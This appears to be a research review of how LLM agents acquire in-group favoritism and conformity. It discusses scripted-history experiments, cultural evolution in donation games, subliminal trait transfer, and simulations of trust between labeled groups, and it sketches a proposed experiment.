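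Another experiment helps show whether a Blue agent had learned to help Blue or to help whichever group it belonged to. Chen gave agents scripted later rounds in which they had moved to another group, then had them divide points between a stranger from the old group and one from the new. Agents on 14 of the 15 models favored the stranger from the new group. This suggests they had learned to help their own group, though the scripted rounds after the move may also have influenced them.

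Agents also favored insiders when group labels were hidden, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of a lasting group bias. Chen tested a simpler explanation, that an agent recognizes a candidate's code, such as A7, and remembers which group that candidate belongs to. In this test, called an alias control, candidates appeared under new codes while the agent's record still used the old ones. Favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of 15 models when labels were hidden. With labels visible, the new codes made almost no difference in 11 models and shifted the result by at most 1.4 points in the rest.

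The alias control shows that agents need to know either who the candidates are or which group they belong to in order to show favoritism. Without that information, they can't apply what they have seen, and no general loyalty remains. Hiding group labels while leaving names visible therefore doesn't remove information about groups.

### Scripted histories

In live play, agents produce the history that later influences them, so Chen replaced the ten rounds with scripts. The table shows the resulting favoritism on five models in the costly version, with labels hidden and the original codes visible. Negative numbers mean agents favored the outsider.

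| What the agent's record shows | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favors itself | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.83 |
| Everyone splits points evenly | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The agent's group favors the other group | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −5.91 | −3.23 |
| Each group favors itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.80 | −4.02 |
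| Only the agent's own choices from the first script | 5.07 | 6.33 | 0.23 | 1.61 | −0.28 |
| Only other agents' choices from the first script | 4.21 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

After agents saw a history of even splits, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all 18 models. After they saw their own group favor the other group, favoritism was negative in all 18. These results are the study's strongest evidence of copying, because neither fixed loyalty to insiders nor growing generosity could explain the reversal. The reversal also answers the data-leakage objection for this experiment.

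GPT-6 Astra's favoritism depended heavily on the history it had seen. In live play, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but after the biased script, it favored insiders by 5.61 points. Its live societies stayed fair because its agents began with even splits and so never saw favoritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way.

Claude Opus 5.5 also split points evenly in live play, but it barely copied favoritism toward its own group when shown scripted examples. It copied generosity toward the other group, though less strongly than most models, and favored an outsider who had treated it well. Chen concludes that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. An even split in live play therefore has at least two possible explanations: the model may be reluctant to favor its own group, or it may have seen no favoritism to copy. Only exposing the model to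 biased behavior can distinguish between them.

In the fourth script, a candidate's personal record conflicts with the behavior of its group. Agents favored the generous outsider on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, but still favored the stingy insider on the four smallest. Showing the labels pushed some mid-sized models back toward the group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favoring the outsider by 1.62 points to favoring the insider by 0.5.

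A general credential seems to be less effective than a personal record. In a variant of their conformity test, Soffer and colleagues described the other participants as safety-aligned or not. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time when its members were labeled safety-aligned and 6.2 percent when they were not, but the models still followed insiders more than outsiders.

### Copying, habit and returned favors

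Chen describes the agents' behavior as conformity to what they have seen their group do. The scripts leave room for two other explanations.

Agents may also favor insiders out of habit. When GPT-4.1-mini saw only its own biased choices, it favored insiders by 5.07 points, more than when it saw only the choices of others. The same was true of 5 of the 15 OpenAI models, and most of the others also showed substantial favoritism after seeing only their own past choices. Once such an agent started favoring insiders, it would probably continue even if it could no longer observe anyone else. In a society of interacting agents, this habit would make imitation look more important than it is.

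GPT-6 Astra provides better evidence that other agents' behavior matters. Other agents' biased choices had a large effect on it (4.96 points), while its own had almost none (0.23). Because Astra also starts out neutral, it comes close to meeting the test for favoritism acquired from others, except that a researcher had to write the biased behavior it observed.

The other explanation is reciprocity. An agent receives more from insiders than from outsiders when each group favors itself, and little from insiders when its own group favors the other. An agent that only repaid good treatment would therefore produce much of the same pattern without copying anyone.

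The strongest models may well be reciprocating how individual agents treated them rather than copying their group. GPT-5.6 Terra favored outsiders by 9.01 points when its whole group did so, and by 8.85 points when its group was loyal but the particular insider had been stingy and the outsider generous. With familiar agents, how they had treated it seems to explain its choices almost completely. Agents that turned down a free offer to join another group often explained that members of their own group had reciprocated their support.

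Reciprocity toward individuals can't explain favoritism between two strangers, but agents could still be repaying the group as a whole or assuming that its new members are as generous as the old ones. To separate these explanations from conformity, a test would have to give an agent equal amounts from both groups while it watches insiders favor one another, which none of Chen's six scripts does.

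Chen also tested the conformity explanation in situations it was not designed to explain. Two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's later favoritism toward the group was 2.3 points if nothing happened afterwards, 6.1 if the two apologized, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them.

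Chen argues that a reprimand works best because it shows what the group approves of. But the reprimand is also a favor to the victim, so reciprocity could also explain its effect. Another result supports the idea that agents infer norms from repeated behavior. When one member cheated, agents on 14 of 15 models gave that member nothing, but treated the rest of the group almost as before.

Chen predicted that agents would become more generous toward insiders in general after seeing a member win a prize and share it with the group. Seeing this made almost no difference, except in the two smallest models. Chen suggests that a single act changes a person's reputation but has to be repeated to establish a norm.

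### Where the first favoritism comes from

The scripts supply the first favoritism directly, so they can't explain how it begins. In live play, the label is the obvious candidate.

The version of the game used in the ten rounds therefore matters. In the experiments after the main comparison of models, Chen used the costless version to form the live histories and the costly version only for the test decisions, so agents built their records in the setting where a label alone has its largest effect. For the main comparison, Chen does not explicitly state which version formed the histories behind the costly results.

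To check whether the label probably started the process, we can compare models that respond similarly to a biased script. The table includes every model that favored insiders by 5.6 to 6.0 points after the script in which each group favors itself.

| Model | Favoritism after biased script | Costless label effect | Costly history effect after live play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
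| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.73 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 3.80 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 6.23 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.98 | 6.91 | 5.20 |
| o4-mini | 5.80 | 8.18 | 5.68 |

These models follow a biased history about equally readily, but they differ greatly in how much bias they develop in live play. The more a bare label affects a model, the larger its history effect. The models rank in almost the same order if we use the label effect from the costly version, so the pattern doesn't depend on which version formed the histories.

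This comparison covers only seven models, and those that react strongly to labels may differ in other ways. A direct test would hide the labels during the ten rounds and reveal them afterwards. If the label starts the process, the history effect should then nearly disappear. Chen concludes that whether a population takes sides depends on how it forms and not on the label, but the table suggests that the label influences how it forms.

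Chance is another possible source. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models how agents that start out neutral can come to agree on a name for something. Each agent has a probability of using each name. A speaker picks one at random according to its probabilities, and the listener then becomes more likely to use that name:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α

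where α sets how strongly one message influences the listener. If α = 0.2 and an undecided listener hears "Dog", its probability of saying "Dog" rises from 0.5 to 0.6. It then passes this small accident on to others, and the whole population can end up saying "Dog". If agents could communicate their exact probabilities, a population that started at 50 percent would stay there.

Chance matters more in smaller populations. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winning name varied from run to run among 8 agents, but among 800, a weak preference for "Cat" made it win consistently.

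In Chen's societies of only eight agents, most models reliably favored insiders. A shared initial bias explains this better than chance events within each society. Chance could start favoritism in the same way, but it would be just as likely to start a habit of favoring outsiders, so in groups this small we would expect some societies to favor insiders and others to favor outsiders.

Testing agents individually can't completely rule out such a bias, because Flint Ashery and colleagues found collective preferences in the word game even among agents that appeared unbiased on their own.

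Agents may maintain an existing pattern even when their instructions give them reasons to oppose it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave 16 of 20 agents a private belief that conflicted with a group norm. Across eight models, 64 to 94 percent of these agents failed to oppose the norm in public. When one participant then objected openly, opposition spread widely in 48 percent of scenarios on GPT-4o and in at most 26 percent on the other seven models.

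The experiment's prompts encouraged silence by telling dissenters that they wanted to fit in, and YS counted neutral statements as conformity. But conformity remained between 52 and 92 percent even without the wish to fit in and the claim that others supported the norm. If favoritism works the same way, a few fair agents might not be enough to end it.

### Why agents follow others

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, which is following others because they seem to know something, from normative conformity, which is following them to be accepted. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to separate the two with a question that has no right answer. They asked models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, gave each model a preference for one fruit and told it that other participants preferred the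 other.

Four of the six models followed the others more often when the vote was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would affect a performance review or that the participants would continue working together. Making the vote public doesn't change which fruit is better, so these models were responding to the social situation. They may have wanted approval, or they may have only reproduced how people usually behave in such situations.

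Bito and colleagues also tested whether influence could spread through an irrelevant trait. In one history, participants repeatedly supported a speaker in a green shirt. A different speaker in a green shirt then gave an opinion. Three of the six models followed this speaker more often than a speaker in a yellow shirt, one model did the opposite, and two never followed either speaker. The result resembles the transfer of favoritism to labeled strangers but is weaker and less consistent, perhaps because shirt color is less informative about a speaker than a group name.

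Models also do not copy every answer a group gives. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models fill gaps in sentences, a hundred times for each question. They then told the models that other participants had all chosen a different word. With ten other participants, models became 49 percentage points more likely to choose that word if they had sometimes chosen it on their own. If they had never chosen it, the increase was 30 points for a word with a similar meaning and zero for one with a very different meaning.

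Claude Opus 5.5 shifted the least toward words it sometimes used itself, but it still shifted by 33 points, compared with 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. So although it resists in-group favoritism, it is not immune to conformity in general. Chen's scripts also suggest that agents can copy an option they would not normally choose. Models that had favored insiders or split points evenly in live play copied favoritism toward outsiders after seeing it for ten rounds.

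Whom an agent follows doesn't always depend on group membership. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), agents acted as auditors while others challenged their estimates without offering new evidence. The agents gave way to colleagues and to a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not give way to the client's chief financial officer. The outside reviewer had no stake in the result, which may have mattered more than which firm the reviewer came from.

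Agents may also do the opposite of what they expect from others if that earns them more. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, tested three models on the Snowdrift game, in which both players benefit if at least one does a job that takes effort. In their version, an agent earns more by doing the opposite of its partner. If the partner does the job, the agent earns 3 by refusing and 2.25 by helping. If the partner refuses, it earns 1.5 by helping and nothing by refusing.

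When Klingborg and colleagues stated in the prompt what share of the community considered helping good, the models generally helped less as this share rose, because they took it as a sign that someone else would help. When the prompt also included that the user cared about conforming, the models generally helped more as the share rose. Agents in Chen's one-shot decisions could not profit from other people's cooperation, so copying may be weaker in games where they can.

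*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that agreement among agents can come from imitation, shared expectations or strategy, and that we can't tell which from behavior alone. In the study's game, 12 agents in groups of four decided how much of a 10-point budget to contribute to a common fund over 20 rounds. The researchers separately added group discussion, private questions about what agents thought others did and should do, and a system in which agents' ratings of one another influenced who played together.

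Asking agents about their expectations raised contributions on all four main models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points. The agents saw their answers again before their next decision, so the questions changed the behavior they were meant to explain. Adding discussion to the questions didn't reliably raise contributions further, but it brought agents' views of what was typical closer together. By the final rounds, the standard deviation of these views was 0.10 points with discussion and 0.32 without.

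These results suggest a way to test what Chen's agents had learned. Researchers could ask some agents, but not others, what their group expects, then check whether the answers predict favoritism better than the agents' own past choices or the points they received do. They would also need to vary the prompt. Muralidharan and colleagues' standard prompt told agents that they could adjust to what others contributed and what the group seemed to expect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the three additions together raised contributions by about 1 point with this prompt, an increase that could be due to chance, but lowered them by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt without this guidance.

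## Strategies passed between generations of language models

Chen's agents followed what they had seen others do, regardless of what it had earned. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), new agents read the strategies of the highest earners before writing their own. This is the closest that experiments with language models have come to payoff-biased imitation. It tests whether a way of treating others can spread among language models because it earns more. It can't show favoritism, because the agents have no groups or labels.

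### Advice from the survivors

Each population has 12 copies of one model. Before playing, every agent reasons about the rules and writes its strategy in one sentence. Each agent starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor can give up any amount, and the recipient gets twice as much. No two agents meet more than once, so a recipient can't return a donation directly. But a donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round. The donor also sees what the agent who received that donation had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

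The six agents with the most resources survive, and six newcomers replace the others. The newcomers' prompt includes the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to adapt this advice into their own strategy. The cycle runs for ten generations. Because the program selects the successful strategies, newcomers don't choose whom to copy, unlike the agents in most simulations.

Small differences in generosity have large effects on the final scores, because donated units double and the recipient can donate them again. If nobody gives anything, everyone ends with 10 units. If every donor gives half of what it has, the average is about 394, and at 60 percent it is about 931. The maximum, when donors always give everything, is 30,720.

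Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations of each model, then five more in which donors could also give up some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over ten generations | Rose in three runs, failed in two | Varied, with several rises and crashes | Fell slightly in all five runs |
| Change in average donation per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
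| Effect of punishment on final resources | Higher | Much lower | Little change |
| Encounters in which the donor punished | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |

First-generation agents gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in the three successful Claude populations, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. When punishment was allowed, Claude's agents punished only about one recipient in 1,700, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain the higher scores. The threat of punishment may have helped, or those five populations may have scored higher by chance.

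The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent from the first generation opened by giving 40 percent, while one from the tenth opened with 62 percent and had a separate formula for recipients that had given less than 24 percent. In the corresponding GPT-4o examples, the opening donation fell from 20 to 6 percent. When donors could see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less among Claude's agents and no longer rose among Gemini's.

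### Success or rewriting

These early results, from models that are now two years old, leave the role of imitation uncertain. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model makes strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if it doesn't help agents succeed. Random errors caused the same problem in Whitaker and colleagues' simulation of prejudice.

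In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts. The agents didn't know about the payments or the bankruptcies.

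In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another condition, without payments, the program removed agents at random and reworded the prompts of random survivors, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. This rise wasn't statistically significant with ten runs, but it was about half as large as the market's. The comparison may overstate the effect of rewriting, since the program replaced two agents per round in the random condition and an average of 0.74 in the market.

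Another of their markets charged agents for every token, or fragment of text, that they produced. It did not charge for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent because agents that wrote less working made more errors. Favoritism could spread as a similar side effect. An agent that refuses outsiders gives less away, so selection for low spending might favor it even if treating the groups differently had no advantage of its own. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. If that founder had favored one label, its descendants might have inherited the preference whether or not it was profitable.

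Later studies of donation games suggest that what spreads depends strongly on the model. *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* (Horibe and Toyokawa, 2025) compared the wording of strategies over successive generations. Claude's strategies converged on cooperation and became less diverse, while Gemini's tended to stay diverse. *Emergence of Reputation-Based Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa, 2026) tested whether free riders could invade populations with culturally evolved strategies. Resistance to invasion varied more than tenfold across four models, and it depended on how strictly agents excluded those that didn't give, not on how well they rewarded those that did.

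According to Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa, the agents never got beyond something like image scoring, a simple rule under which helping improves an agent's reputation and refusing damages it. Under more robust rules, known as the leading eight, reputation also depends on whom the agent refused, so refusing a free rider does no damage. The agents' failure to develop such rules might work against favoritism. In Whitaker and colleagues' model, prejudice survived because an agent's group excused its refusals to help outsiders. If agents counted every refusal as bad, discriminating would damage an agent's reputation, unless they learned to treat the recipient's label as an excuse.

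Other results conflict on how useful reputations are. In *CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation, reputation worked much less well than repeated meetings, and information about a partner's earlier partners did slightly more harm than good, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes had found. The models in *CoopEval* even cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation of competing moral types, agents that helped everyone and agents that reciprocated survived most reliably. Others couldn't misread the behavior of agents that helped everyone, an advantage such agents lacked on Hammond and Axelrod's grid.

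It is also unclear whether language models would imitate successful agents without a program to select those agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the agents carried out assigned strategies accurately, but a pairwise imitation formula determined how those strategies changed. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) let agents see a peer's last choice and its payoff. A simple algorithm benefited from this information, but language models often did not. One model, GPT-OSS, earned about half as much reward per token when it could observe others as when it learned alone.

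### Traits passed on through training

Agents can also inherit behavior through training, without reading any advice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), they found that this happens even with number sequences, provided that both models share a base model.

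*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald" and have it write number sequences. They train a "student" model on the sequences without showing it the instruction, then ask the student for its favorite color. Subliminal learning has occurred if the student becomes more likely to answer "emerald". Related answers can become more likely too.

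A model with two weights, A and B, shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose it answers number questions with A + B and color questions with B alone. Both weights start at 1, and the teacher's instruction has the same effect as changing them to 1.2 and 1.4. The teacher then answers number questions with 2.6, while an untrained student answers with 2. Training the student to answer 2.6 raises both of its weights equally, to 1.3. Its answer to color questions also rises from 1 to 1.3, closer to the teacher's 1.4, although it was never trained on color questions. A student that starts with A = 3 and B = 1 answers number questions with 4. Training it to answer 2.6 lowers both weights by 0.7, so its answer to color questions falls from 1 to 0.3, further from the teacher's.

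Real language models can pass traits to student models trained on their data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces this transfer to a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to push it toward a trait. In a test with cats as the trait, students trained on data from a steered teacher expressed it about 20 times as often as a reference model. Removing the pattern from the training data prevented the transfer.

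Researchers disagree about whether the shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, unless training on similar data has given the two models similar internal structures. It points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models that differed in initial weights, training text, size or architecture. These were base models rather than the chat models that usually serve as agents, so a shared starting point may still matter in practice. Agents that are copies of one model have a shared starting point in any case.

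Subliminal learning seems better at preserving a trait than at strengthening it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), where each student becomes the next one's teacher, a trait that reached the first student faded slowly but persisted. So repeated training of this kind is unlikely to create favoritism in a neutral population. But it could spread existing favoritism if developers trained new agents on the outputs of the highest earners and those earners happened to favor their own group. Deleting every mention of groups from the outputs might not prevent this.

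Whether favoritism can pass between models in this way is unknown. The usual experiments use teachers that like something, such as owls, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* argues that these experiments can't show whether the student acquires the liking or only the concept of an owl. A student whose teacher favored Blue might likewise mention Blue more often without giving Blue agents anything extra. In-group favoritism also depends on the agent's own group, so a Gold student that acquired it from a Blue teacher would have to favor Gold rather than Blue.

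### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given group labels to a population of language models that pass on strategies over generations. Vallinder and Hughes suggested, but did not run, a related extension in which agents meet insiders often and outsiders rarely. Chen's societies and the team games in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* use group labels but do not include successive generations of agents.

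The missing experiment could use two groups of 12 agents with nonsense labels that the program reassigns for each run. The groups should be the same size, because Chen found that in societies of three against nine, history had a stronger effect on minority members (5.8 points) than on majority members (4.3). Each newcomer would take the label of the agent it replaces, so that strategies could cross between groups but labels could not. GPT-6 Astra would suit this experiment because it ignores a bare label but follows a biased history.

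Donors must be able to keep their points, and each should meet as many members of their own group as outsiders. Donors also need to see how recipients have behaved, because otherwise refusing would always be the better strategy and there would be little giving to study. The prompt also needs careful wording. In Chen's task, where agents gave up nothing of their own, deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

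The program should assign the first strategies, since agents that write their own may build in a label effect. Each group could have three agents with each of these rules:

| Share given to insiders | Share given to outsiders |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 20% |

The average bias is then zero. Agents following the second rule give away about as much as those following the first, so giving less can't by itself explain why one rule spreads and the other disappears.

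The main comparison is between in-group learning, where newcomers read the strategies of the three highest earners in their own group, and global learning, where they read those of the three highest earners overall. Each condition needs a control in which the program removes agents at random and newcomers read the strategies of three random agents from the same pool. The difference between each condition and its control is the effect of copying success. In a fifth condition, newcomers would receive one of the four original rules instead of copying.

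After each generation, the researchers would have every agent divide points between two strangers, one with each label, while keeping as many as it liked. Giving the same test to a fresh agent with a label but no strategy would measure the label effect. A label could also influence newcomers while they rewrite the advice. To detect this, the researchers could give a newcomer the same strategies twice, the second time with "own group" and "other group" swapped. If F is the favoritism in what it writes the first time and M the favoritism in what it writes the second time, then

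copied bias = (F − M) / 2

fixed bias = (F + M) / 2

Chen's scripts, in which groups favored either themselves or the other side, allow a rough estimate of how much of an agent's bias is copied and how much is fixed, although the labels were hidden. An agent that only copies would reverse its bias completely between the two scripts, so its fixed bias would be zero. If it ignored the advice, it would write the same thing both times and have a copied bias of zero. GPT-4.1-mini's favoritism was 5.97 points with the first script and −5.04 with the second, which gives a copied bias of 5.5 and a fixed bias of 0.5. Claude Opus 5.5 has a copied bias of 2.0 and a fixed bias of −1.2, which favors outsiders.

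Giving the surviving strategies to agents with the opposite label would show whether those strategies favor an agent's own group or favor one particular label regardless of the agent's group.

If favoritism rose from zero under in-group or global learning, and rose clearly less in the random version of the same condition, imitation of success would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in both, the model's own rewriting of strategies would explain it better. Each population counts as one observation, and Vallinder and Hughes's runs varied so much that each condition would need perhaps 20 populations. Their Claude runs cost $10.21 each, so a hundred runs with twice as many agents would have cost about $2,000 at 2024 prices.

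A further condition could pass on strategies by training student models on teachers' outputs, which would contain only number sequences. Some teachers would favor their own group and others the opposite group. If the two sets of students differed in whom they gave points to, they would have acquired the preference and not just the idea of a group.

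## How repeated interaction turns small preferences into divided populations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers assigned agents to groups and then measured how the agents treated one another. Agents that interact repeatedly can also form their own groups, and a slight preference for one label can add up to a lasting difference in trust.

### Groups that form without labels

In *The Emergence of “Us and Them” in 80 Lines of Code*, Gray, Rand and colleagues (2014) simulated identical agents with no tags. Every pair has a closeness between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. In each round, the program picks a random pair, and the two agents interact with a probability equal to their closeness. If they do, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperates with that same probability.

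Afterwards, the program adjusts their closeness according to a rule for reciprocity. If both agents cooperated, it divides the distance between their closeness and 1 by a number r. If both defected, it divides their closeness by r. If only one cooperated, their closeness stays the same. With r = 3, mutual cooperation raises closeness from 0.5 to 0.83, and mutual defection lowers it to 0.17. The two outcomes are equally likely at first, but at 0.83 mutual cooperation is 25 times as likely as mutual defection, and at 0.17 the reverse is true. The first chance outcome between two agents therefore strongly affects whether they become friends.

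A second rule, transitivity, makes agents share opinions about third parties. After two agents cooperate, they compare how close each is to every other agent, and the one with the weaker opinion moves toward the other's view. Suppose one agent's closeness to a third agent is 0.62 and its partner's is 0.10. The first agent's opinion is weaker because 0.62 is nearer to the neutral value of 0.5. If the strength of this rule, t, is 2, the first agent's closeness to the third agent halves to 0.31.

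With 50 agents, groups formed at every setting that included both reciprocity and opinion copying. Agents earned an average of 0 points per game without reciprocity, 0.24 with reciprocity alone and 0.47 with both rules. Reciprocity alone let individual pairs learn to cooperate, so copying opinions seems to have joined the pairs into groups. This copying is a kind of imitation, but agents copy whoever feels more strongly, not whoever earns more.

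However, the two rules don't guarantee a divided population. Gray and colleagues measured grouping with a clustering coefficient. It reached its maximum of 1 in all these simulations, but a single group that includes everyone also scores 1. Runs with identical settings sometimes ended in one large group, sometimes in several and sometimes with mostly isolated agents. One large group formed when the researchers made agents more trusting by raising their chance of cooperating at any given closeness, and no groups formed when they made agents suspicious enough.

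These agents also don't favor anyone just for being a member of their group. They treat friends well because of past meetings and what other friends think. A newcomer would be equally close to everyone, with nothing to identify it as an insider. The model explains how groups could exist before labels do, but agents need some sign of who belongs before they can favor strangers from their own group.

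### Robots that remember their partners

In *Emergent in-group bias*, Miletitch and Raviv (2026) gave swarm robots two abilities they usually lack. The robots could remember individual partners, and they were more or less willing to interact with each one depending on how earlier meetings had gone. In-group bias emerged without any markers or tags, and it was robust across the environments they tested.

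Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues, in *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, describe an earlier version that helps explain why. Fifty simulated robots, 25 from each of two nests, search for food. When two robots meet, one of them says a word. If the other already knows that word, they win the game and both forget every other word. If not, they lose, and the listener adds the word to its list. Each robot then updates its willingness to play with that partner:

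new willingness = k × share of games won together + (1 − k) × old willingness

Here k rises from 0 to 1 over the pair's first ten games. After that, willingness equals the share of games they have won. A robot that refuses to play attacks the other and sends it back to its nest.

The robots can't tell which nest another robot comes from, but they meet nestmates more often. Robots in each nest therefore agree on a word sooner than the whole swarm. As long as the nests use different words, most games between robots from different nests fail. The robots became willing to play with nearly all their nestmates but rejected many robots from the other nest.

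Copying words created the difference between the nests, and robots' memory of individual partners turned it into a bias. As in Chen's alias control, the bias would presumably disappear if robots could no longer recognize individuals. Favoring nestmates also had a practical advantage, because games with them were more likely to succeed. That advantage could disappear too, since the whole swarm eventually tended to agree on one word. Agreement took longest when the nests were far apart and the robots started out unwilling to play, so refusing to interact can preserve the difference that makes interactions fail. Refusals also reduced the food supply, because robots sent home by other robots had less time to search.

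### Five hundred turns with a group label

Group labels may affect how language models treat each other from their first meeting. In the May 2026 simulation, Lee tested how such an effect accumulates. Each run had 20 agents, ten labeled Kappa and ten labeled Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent chose how to act toward a randomly selected partner. A fixed rule then changed the trust between them, which started at 0.5 and could range from 0 to 1.

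| Act | Change in the actor's trust in its partner | Change in the partner's trust in the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Stay neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about someone else | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticize | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip about an agent also lowered the partner's trust in that agent by 0.05. Agents saw their current trust scores before each decision, so earlier acts could influence later ones.

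Lee ran six models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, 20 times each under three conditions. Agents couldn't see their partners' labels in the first condition but could in the second. The third, called scarcity, kept the labels visible but let each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The program replaced any further attempts with neutral acts. The table shows how much more agents trusted insiders than outsiders at the end. Its last column gives the gap we would expect with visible labels from adding up the agents' acts.

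| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Scarcity | Expected from acts, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.14 |
| Falcon 3 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.06 |
| Mistral NeMo | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.03 |

When labels were hidden, the gap stayed near zero throughout the run. Particular agents could still have formed friendships, as in Gray and colleagues' model, but Lee's measure would detect those friendships only if they happened to follow the labels.

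With visible labels, all six models favored insiders, but the populations were far from divided into two groups. Lee connected agents in a network if their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then measured whether agents with the same label were more often connected. Only Qwen3 and Falcon 3 scored above zero, at 0.09 and 0.08. The other four scored between −0.04 and −0.01, slightly above the −0.05 we would expect by chance when each agent has nine possible insiders and ten possible outsiders.

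### What the models chose and what the rule added

The trust gap combines the models' choices with the effects of a rule that Lee wrote. To separate them, we can start with how much more trust an act added, on average, when it was directed at an insider rather than an outsider. For Qwen3 the difference was 0.054, roughly a third of the trust a compliment adds. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair interacts about 2.6 times in 500 turns. Multiplying 0.054 by 2.6 gives the 0.14 in the last column of the table.

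The actual gap was smaller than this sum in every model, probably because trust can't rise above 1. When agents are friendly to almost everyone, many pairs reach that limit and no longer differ in trust. However, the rule makes each friendly act raise the recipient's trust as well as the actor's. This effect was built into the rule, not chosen by the models, and without it the gaps would have been about half as large.

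Lee describes the effect as compounding and estimates that each percentage point of difference in how often insiders and outsiders receive compliments adds about 0.012 to the final gap. This seems too high. Llama 3.1 complimented insiders 11.9 percentage points more often than outsiders, so the estimate predicts a gap of about 0.14, more than four times the actual 0.033. A prediction based on counting interactions is about 0.05. The gap was still growing at turn 500, but steady favoritism would produce the same growth without compounding. To show that bias compounds, Lee would need to compare how agents with the same history treat insiders and outsiders early and late in a run.

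Imitation is also an unlikely cause, because agents hardly ever gossiped and so had almost no opportunity to learn how others treated third parties. Each agent acted about 25 times, and a small effect of labels on each decision is enough to explain the results.

The effect weakened but persisted when agents saw fewer labels. In the main version, an agent saw up to 21 labels per turn because they appeared beside every name in its list of trust scores. When Lee showed only the agent's own label and its partner's, the effect was 34 to 80 percent as large, depending on the model.

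Telling agents that their groups were competing halved the bias for Qwen3 and nearly eliminated it for Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2, but raised it slightly for Falcon 3 and OLMo 2. The three models whose bias nearly disappeared gave compliments in 98 to 99 percent of turns, which left little room to treat anyone worse. The lack of a general increase in bias counts against the idea that the models favored insiders merely because they took the labels as an instruction to do so.

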